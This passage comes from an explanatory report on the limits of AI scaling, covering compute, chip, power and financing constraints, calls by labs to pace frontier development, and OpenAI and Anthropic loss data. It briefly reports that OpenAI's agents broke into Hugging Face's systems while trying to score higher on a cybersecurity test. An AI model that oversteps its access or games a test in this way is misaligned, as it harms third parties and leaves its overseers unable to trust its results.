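People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Someone who heard and read 20,000 words a day for twenty years would take in 146 million words, or about 180 million tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 80,000 times as many. Even someone who listened to rapid speech for every waking hour of those twenty years would take in only about 1.3 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's total.

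The 200 million tokens in Kim and colleagues' experiments are close to this human amount. Their best estimate of the loss with unlimited computation was 3.17, compared with a floor of about 1.9 for unlimited text. No known training method gets close to that floor with only as much language as a person receives.

The comparison is unfair. A large model knows far more facts, languages and programming tools than any person, and it could not have learned them from 180 million tokens. People also see, touch and try things out, and evolution has shaped the brains they are born with. Forethought considers learning from examples in a prompt much more efficient than training from scratch, though it still expects AI to need more data than people to learn a new skill.

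The regret bound gives a rough idea of how much evolution's head start could matter. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits. Suppose this is enough to describe how a newborn brain learns, leaving aside the machinery of cells and everything people learn through their senses. Solomonoff induction could then do worse than a person at predicting text by at most about 6 billion bits in total. Over 180 million tokens, that is 33 bits per token, while blind guessing among 50,000 tokens loses only about 16 bits. So the bound doesn't guarantee that even the ideal learner would match a person on a human amount of text. Over 15 trillion tokens, the bound is 0.0004 bits per token, so the head start hardly matters.

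The large difference in total data therefore doesn't prove that deep learning is a poor approximation to the ideal. The slowness of further training is better evidence that it is, because a model that has read trillions of tokens has had enough data to make up for what evolution gave people. Small experiments are further evidence, because ordinary training needed several times more text than training with stronger weight decay and model averaging. Nobody knows how much more text such methods could save.

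## Can computing power, energy, money or policy stop scaling?

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Shortages of chips, grid connections or money could slow that growth within a few years. Spending cannot keep growing at its recent rate through the 2030s unless AI transforms the economy, but physics allows far more computation than anyone can now afford.

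### How fast has training computation grown?

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as many. Most of the growth came from bigger machines, and some of the rest came from longer training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that each year the performance of the leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5, their hardware cost by 1.9 and their power needs by 2.

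In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would mean a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, as many times larger than GPT-4's as GPT-4's was than GPT-2's. Epoch estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
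| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ was probably feasible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. A later report, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, also forecast that scaling would continue through 2030.

Data centres have so far kept up with the forecast. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, was due to reach the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July 2026. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the chips average 40% of that speed, such a site could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is 200 times the number used to train GPT-4, and about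 three times what the 2024 trend implies for the end of 2026.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If the number at the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, one site could hold that many in about 2029. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site in Epoch AI's list of plans, should have 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

### Chips, memory and packaging

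An AI chip uses advanced packaging to join processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processors running. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's H100s would take up only about 5% of the capacity of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips. TSMC had plenty of room to make more processors, but packaging and memory were scarce. It was more than doubling its packaging capacity that year and planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026.

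The study projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30 to 100% a year and that new chips would be about 44% faster each year, so the total computing power of each year's new chips would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. According to Epoch AI, the actual factor has been about 2.5 since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

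By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100 equivalents, and the world's stock had tripled that year. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027. That is roughly the 2024 study's estimate of how many the world would need by 2030, assuming one developer could get a fifth of them for its largest run.

Shortages may prevent this. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Developers also need chips to serve their users, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. But manufacturers can build more memory and packaging plants, so these shortages delay growth rather than permanently limit it. If computation would otherwise grow fourfold a year, a one-year delay makes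 the largest run on a given date a quarter of the size it would have been.

### Electricity and grid connections

Epoch AI worked out how much power a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need by starting from a known case. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. Each needed 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the total was 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that the run would last three times as long. The power needed would then grow only about 200-fold:

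27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 gigawatts

In early 2026 the largest AI data centre, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle in Indiana, had a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, it would reach 6 gigawatts around early 2028.

The world can generate enough electricity for this. The IEA's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects that data centres of all kinds will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA's earlier projection of 950 terawatt-hours was about 3% of world demand and about twice what data centres used in 2025. The agency also tracks 93 sites built specifically for AI. Their capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts in September 2026,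 and should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete.

Getting the electricity to the right place is harder. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers plan more data centres than the grids can support at peak demand, and the IEA expects that some will never be built. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that transmission projects can take three to five times as long to build as the data centres they serve. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, including power plants, batteries and large users of electricity, are waiting for a grid connection. The agency estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could let grids connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term. Under such rules, a data centre might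 get a connection sooner if it agrees to use less power when demand peaks.

Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power from natural gas. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. But a plant that has to be reliable on its own needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are scarce after orders rose by 70% in 2025. AI data centres are also unusually hard to supply because their demand can repeatedly swing by more than half their capacity within a second, so developers are installing batteries to smooth it.

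Epoch AI estimated that by 2030, supplying power would cost around 40% as much as the chips it runs. A developer that can afford the chips can therefore probably afford the power plants, but it would need to order them three to five years ahead. The 2024 study correctly identified power as an early constraint, though chip supply now seems about as tight.

### How long can a training run take?

A developer short of chips could train for longer, but chips and algorithms improve while the run is under way. Suppose that a model must be ready by a fixed date and that the developer cannot upgrade the machine or the method during training. An earlier start adds training time but commits the developer to slower technology. If the effective speed of the best technology grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of *L* years achieves a total proportional to

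*L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. If only the machines improve, by a factor of 2.5 a year, *g* is 0.92 and the best length is about 13 months. If algorithms also improve at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the combined factor is about 7 a year and the best length is about six months. Epoch AI similarly assumed runs of two to nine months, and thought they would probably not exceed six months unless progress slowed. Slower progress would make longer runs worthwhile, which would make up for a small part of the lost growth.

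Delays between chips matter because a training run can last only so long. A network's layers must run in order, and training must update the weights after each batch of text before starting the next. Extra chips can share the work within a layer or a batch, but they have to exchange results, and each exchange takes time. Epoch AI estimated the resulting limit in four steps.

1. One matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and exchanging the results among eight chips takes another 9.2. That makes 13.7 microseconds.
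2. Each layer needs four such multiplications, and training passes through the layer twice, once forwards and once backwards. The minimum is therefore 8 × 13.7 ≈ 110 microseconds per layer, which Epoch AI rounded up to 120.
3. A model with about 850 layers then needs at least 0.1 seconds per batch, so it can process about 230 million batches in nine months.
4. If each batch has 60 million tokens, the model can train on 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens. At Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, it would have 700 trillion parameters, and training would take about 6 × 10³¹ operations.

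Larger groups of chips take longer to exchange data, which lowers the limit to about 7 × 10³⁰ operations in another of Epoch AI's examples. Epoch AI's estimates of the limit range from 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³². The lower end is 6,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4, and training computation growing fivefold a year would take more than five years to reach it.

Larger batches would raise the limit, but beyond a certain size they make training less efficient. That size may grow with the model, which could raise the limit by about a factor of ten. Connecting the chips more directly or using fewer layers would also help. Light travels almost three kilometres in the 9.2 microseconds that eight neighbouring chips take to exchange results, so most of the delay comes from engineering rather than the speed of light.

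Spreading a run over several distant sites gives access to more power, but the sites must then exchange updates after every batch. Synchronising them over an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre would take 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could still make 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ operations. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. With a single network switch of the 2024 type, sending the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds per batch, which would cap the run at about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. But companies could lay more fibre and add more switches for much less than the chips cost. Epoch AI expected this to raise the cap to at least 3 × 10²⁹ by 2030.

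### How much more can developers spend?

Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

This growth has been fast partly because the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the total.

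Total investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers have used up their room to grow, continued fourfold annual growth in computing power would require investment to more than double each year, even allowing for better chips. If investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $128 trillion in 2034, more than the world's current annual output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

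The table shows how many more tenfold increases in the cost of a training machine various budgets would allow. It starts from New Carlisle, which cost about $35 billion.

| Budget for one machine | Comparable to | Tenfold increases from $35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Three sites like New Carlisle | 0.5 |
| $1 trillion | A year of the world's AI investment | 1.5 |
| $7 trillion | Possible total spending on data centres by 2030 | 2.3 |
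| $60 trillion | A year's pay for all the world's workers | 3.2 |

The third budget comes from The Information, which combined a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey with an estimate by Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. A single training run uses up only part of a site's value. If a $35 billion site lasts five years, a 100-day run accounts for about $2 billion of its cost, but someone still has to pay the full $35 billion in advance.

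A budget of $1 trillion would therefore allow one and a half more tenfold increases. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, each would remove about a third of the remaining reducible loss. Computing power also gets cheaper. Epoch AI notes that a dollar has historically bought about 30% more AI computing power each year, or ten times as much after about nine years. If algorithms also improve at the central estimated rate, a constant budget would buy the equivalent of ten times as much computation in less than two years. That rate is very uncertain, and part of the algorithmic progress may depend on the growth in computation itself.

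Even if spending stayed constant, the stock of chips would keep growing for a while. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, five years of equal spending would buy nine times as much as the first year alone. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" when spending levels off, although computation would grow more slowly.

### Will investors keep paying?

The companies building data centres can no longer pay for them out of their own income. Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They and the AI developers increasingly have to borrow.

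Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's example to argue that borrowing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme. Lenders have since committed nearly all of it. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The chipmaker Broadcom, which profits from the sale, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt carries 5.75% interest, while lenders asked 8.5% for the unprotected part. They also lent $15.2 billion for five data centres, with similar support from Google.

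The example shows that lenders will finance very large projects against future revenue, but most of them wanted a richer company to share the risk. Suppliers can take on only a limited amount of that risk. Broadcom and Google would face losses just as demand for their chips was falling.

Revenue has so far grown fast enough to reassure lenders. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing of 2 November. But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company can keep these commitments only if it keeps growing fast.

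Investors became more doubtful that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. One fund that invests in AI infrastructure companies had lost over 43% of its value since the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable. The IEA had warned that the pace of building would depend on market sentiment, because the projects need so much outside capital.

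If lenders lost confidence, they could withdraw within weeks, which could stop growth faster than any shortage of equipment. The existing chips and data centres would remain, and lending could resume if revenue caught up. Growth would stop permanently only if returns stayed too low to justify larger machines.

### How far away are the physical limits?

Physics sets a minimum for the energy that computation uses. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 with its supporting equipment uses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. If we assume that a 16-bit operation erases about 1,000 bits, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, and the H100 uses roughly 600,000 times as much.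 Epoch AI found that the efficiency of AI chips has improved by 28% a year, and at that rate closing the gap would take about 54 years. Ordinary silicon technology will probably reach its limits well before then. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory go below Landauer's minimum.

The energy supply is a nearer limit. The IEA's projections imply that the world will use an average of about 3.6 terawatts of electricity in 2030, or 3,300 times New Carlisle's capacity. If the largest machine's power use kept doubling every year, as it has recently, the machine would need all of that electricity in about 12 years. Exponential growth in power use must therefore end within a couple of decades at most, though computation could keep growing as chips become more efficient.

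Shortages of memory, turbines and grid connections delay growth by months or years, until factories and power companies can supply more. Limited money and energy would end growth at the present rate, probably in the 2030s, unless the economy starts growing much faster. Only a finite energy supply, combined with the minimum energy that physics requires for each operation, would stop growth altogether.

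None of these would be an in-principle ceiling on deep learning, because they restrict any learner that runs on a computer.

### Could governments or developers choose to stop?

In 2026 several leading developers began asking for ways to slow their own development. In June Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced models (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car without a brake pedal. OpenAI then called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

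In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its training in response. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a further reason for caution, citing early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules. Safety concerns have therefore already delayed scaling, though only briefly and at one company.

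More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that July, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Zvi reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that one signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, said he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

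Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains in its title why companies want governments involved. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but one that slows down alone gives its rivals the lead. An agreement removes that disadvantage only if each company can check that the others are complying. Governments may also be too slow to arrange one. Amodei compares them in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

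Pachocki went further in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". In November OpenAI published his more specific proposal. Developers would commit not to cross an agreed limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone could be a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. A second limit and milestone would follow. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not say where the first limit should be.

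Unlike a limit on computation, a limit on loss would not weaken as algorithms improve. If algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given loss every eight months, after two years a fixed cap on computation would allow a model that once needed eight times as much. But loss is harder for outsiders to check. Large data centres are visible from satellites, and Epoch AI's database already covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Companies also measure loss on different texts, and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code. Pachocki acknowledges that comparison between companies is a problem, and that teaching models to reason at length makes them much more capable without lowering their loss. A company could therefore respect the limit and still build far more capable systems.

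Binding limits on scaling would need legislation. As of early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the most relevant to scaling. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which could make larger models less profitable without directly limiting training. All three proposals would let the government block dangerous models, but an American law would not bind developers in other countries.

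## What has happened to the returns from scale by late 2026?

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between 2023 and 2025, then fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI's models became more capable throughout. Larger training runs seem to explain only part of the fall in loss and only part of the gains in ability.

### The apparent wall of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, then called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The policy paper *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence of a limit to pretraining and pointed out that the AI laws then in preparation largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI.

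OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, and many users thought the improvement too small for the price. Figures from December 2026 help explain the disappointment. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Chinese news site IT之家 gives his numbers in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

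| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, so the larger pretraining run probably helped. But o1, which OpenAI had introduced five months earlier, scored higher still with no improvement in loss, because it used reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

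These figures also help explain why OpenAI used a smaller pretraining run for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Computation was improving models more in later training than in pretraining. A larger run would also have tied up more chips. Memory was probably another constraint, because a company has to serve its models to users, and machines with enough memory to serve models with several trillion parameters were scarce until late 2025.

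Progress sped up during the period when scaling had supposedly hit a wall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on its index grew 90% faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. The time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

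Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, some of the acceleration was specific to the kinds of work developers trained for. Developers also made several changes within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so the data don't show how much each one contributed.

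### The fall in OpenAI's loss

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models to support his proposal for limits tied to loss. On a fixed set of the company's own code, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to solve open mathematical problems.

METR fitted two straight lines to these data, joined at the date that gave the best fit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and takes about one at the new rate. Both slopes are rough, because OpenAI published losses for only 13 models and METR left the newest, which is unreleased, out of the fit.

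OpenAI admits that the measure has weaknesses besides missing the gains from reasoning and being hard to compare between companies. The loss does not correspond to any task people care about. Loss on code is also a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. If a developer adds more code to its training data, the drop in loss could likewise overstate how much its model's general ability has improved.

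The irreducible loss, or floor, of OpenAI's code is also unknown, and the size of the improvement depends heavily on it. If the floor is 0.6, GPT-4 was 0.31 above it and the later model was 0.16 above, so the gap shrank by 48%. If the floor is 0.3, the gap shrank from 0.61 to 0.46, or by 25%. The floors in the table are illustrative. The third column shows how much more computation would have produced the same fall with no change in methods, based on the exponent for computation in the corrected Chinchilla formula, 0.178.

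| Assumed floor | Share of the gap closed between 0.91 and 0.76 | Equivalent increase in computation | Time from 0.76 to the floor at 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48% | 41 times | 1 year |
| 0.45 | 33% | 9 times | 2 years |
| 0.3 | 25% | 5 times | 3 years |

That exponent comes from web text and may be different for OpenAI's code, but the same measurements could represent a fivefold gain or a fortyfold one. The last column also shows that the steep line cannot continue for long. With a floor of 0.6, the loss would have to level off within about a year of reaching 0.76, even if the models kept improving. OpenAI expects this leveling off, and expects smaller reductions in loss near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence. At the new rate, the loss would reach Pachocki's next region of interest, from 0.68 to 0.70, only about five or six months after reaching 0.76.

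### Is the acceleration real?

Toby Ord, who had argued that the returns to scale are poor, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out text. A small sample may be unrepresentative, but every model predicted the same text, so much of the resulting error should cancel when one compares the models.

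A change in the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, could distort the comparison more. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses do not correct for this. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4's average loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 910 / 950 ≈ 0.96. The model would look worse by 0.05, which is more than two years of progress at METR's earlier rate.

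An uncorrected change of tokenizer could therefore have hidden real progress around 2024 and made the later acceleration look sharper than it was. It could not have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Measuring loss per byte of text would remove the problem, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has suggested this for comparisons between companies.

Other companies' results make it less likely that the fall itself is an artefact. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and measured a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably did not train on OpenAI's private code, so a model can reach a low loss without having seen the test material. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a curve from Anthropic's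 own measurements that also falls over time. Its last three points are unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the November model had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

A real fall in loss need not bring an equally sudden rise in ability. The Epoch index and METR's own capability index, MCI, show no break to match the one in OpenAI's losses. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis from METR's research note of 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model's ability on a long problem depends on how well it predicts each token and on how much it gains from writing more of them. In 2024 and 2025, better use of additional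 tokens could have raised ability while the loss stood still. If that use then improved more slowly as the loss began to fall, ability would have stayed near its old trend. METR describes the note as less thoroughly checked than its usual reports.

### How much of the gain came from scale?

Under a scaling law, steady growth in computation lowers the loss by less each year, because each year removes the same share of the shrinking gap between the loss and its floor. The acceleration therefore needs another explanation, but the slow years are at least as strange under the same law. Training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year on average since 2020. At that rate, the corrected Chinchilla exponent implies that a quarter of the gap would disappear each year. Starting from a loss of 0.91, the first year's fall would be about 0.08 if the floor is 0.6, or 0.15 if the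 floor is 0.3. OpenAI's loss fell far more slowly than that before 2026 and has since fallen at close to the higher rate.

This fits an explanation by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a reply to METR's analysis. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using chips it had bought in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The bend in METR's fit falls at about the same time. gw presents this as the explanation that others should have to beat, not as certainly right. If it is right, the recent rate overstates what OpenAI can sustain, because applying the backlog of research was a one-time gain.

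OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to automation, though it says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. OpenAI does not separate the effect of research from that of computation.

The evidence from Anthropic points more strongly away from scale. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and another author of the 2020 scaling laws, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 凤凰网. Some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so these models used less than five times as much computation. If training computation had grown fivefold a year, it would have increased 125-fold in three years. With unchanged methods,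 a fivefold increase would remove only about a quarter of the reducible loss, so most of the improvement since GPT-4 must have come from better methods and data.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff had access to Anthropic's internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computation used for each. They concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work on AI research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts that share at about 80%, so faster growth in training computation would explain little of the acceleration.

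METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks and much of the other evidence from the published report. METR wrote in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

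In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different possible cause for Anthropic's acceleration: large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The speed-up of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace of progress did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, at about the time when this training could have begun to improve its models. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, since the agents of 2024 were too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why they should be credited with Anthropic's.

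dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, combined with progress 1.63 times as fast afterwards. Mythos models belong to a larger family than the Opus models before them, so part of the jump may be a return to model size after all. The public data cannot decide between a jump with a moderate acceleration and a smooth doubling of the pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models does make it harder to explain everything with a single jump.

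Computation is still important. A count of the operations in one training run leaves out the experiments that produced its methods, the computation that generated its training data, and the AI systems that helped with the research. All of these grow with a company's stock of chips. But judging by the record of 2026, developers have mostly shifted the scaling curve, so that a training run of the same size produces a better model, and have only partly moved further along it with larger runs.

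### How reliable are the gains?

Work that passes a benchmark's tests may not be good enough to use. In March 2026 METR looked at code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems graded by automatic tests. METR's *Notes* report that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. METR adds that the agents might have done better with human feedback.

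In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the task lengths that forecasters infer from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have released on work inside their own companies. He finds that the tasks AI could complete at these companies were far shorter than the benchmarks implied.

Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks. A computer has to be able to mark the answer right or wrong, which favours clear, self-contained problems, whereas real work has unclear goals and depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. METR is aware of the difficulty. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that AI R&D-relevant capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

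A large gap between benchmarks and real work doesn't necessarily mean slower progress at work. Suppose AI can handle 32-hour tasks on benchmarks but only one-hour tasks at work, a gap of five doublings. If both lengths doubled every six months, performance at work would be two and a half years behind but improving just as quickly. Naam argues, however, that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period, and company records depend partly on which tasks employees choose to hand over. Naam also had little or no data from Anthropic, whose progress METR found to be accelerating.

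## Why is the scaling hypothesis still disputed?

Most well-known critics of scaling accept that AI improved a great deal in 2026. They disagree with the leading laboratories about what caused the improvement and how far it extends beyond mathematics and programming. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 specialists in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026). The survey came before the mathematical results of 2026, but some of the most prominent sceptics have repeated their objections since.

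### What counts as scaling?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks alone are not enough. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he proposed combining them with symbolic AI, the older tradition in which programmers write explicit rules. In an interview published on 7 November 2026, he said that every company now does this but none wants to admit it. He therefore sees the progress since late 2023 as evidence for his position rather than for the scaling hypothesis.

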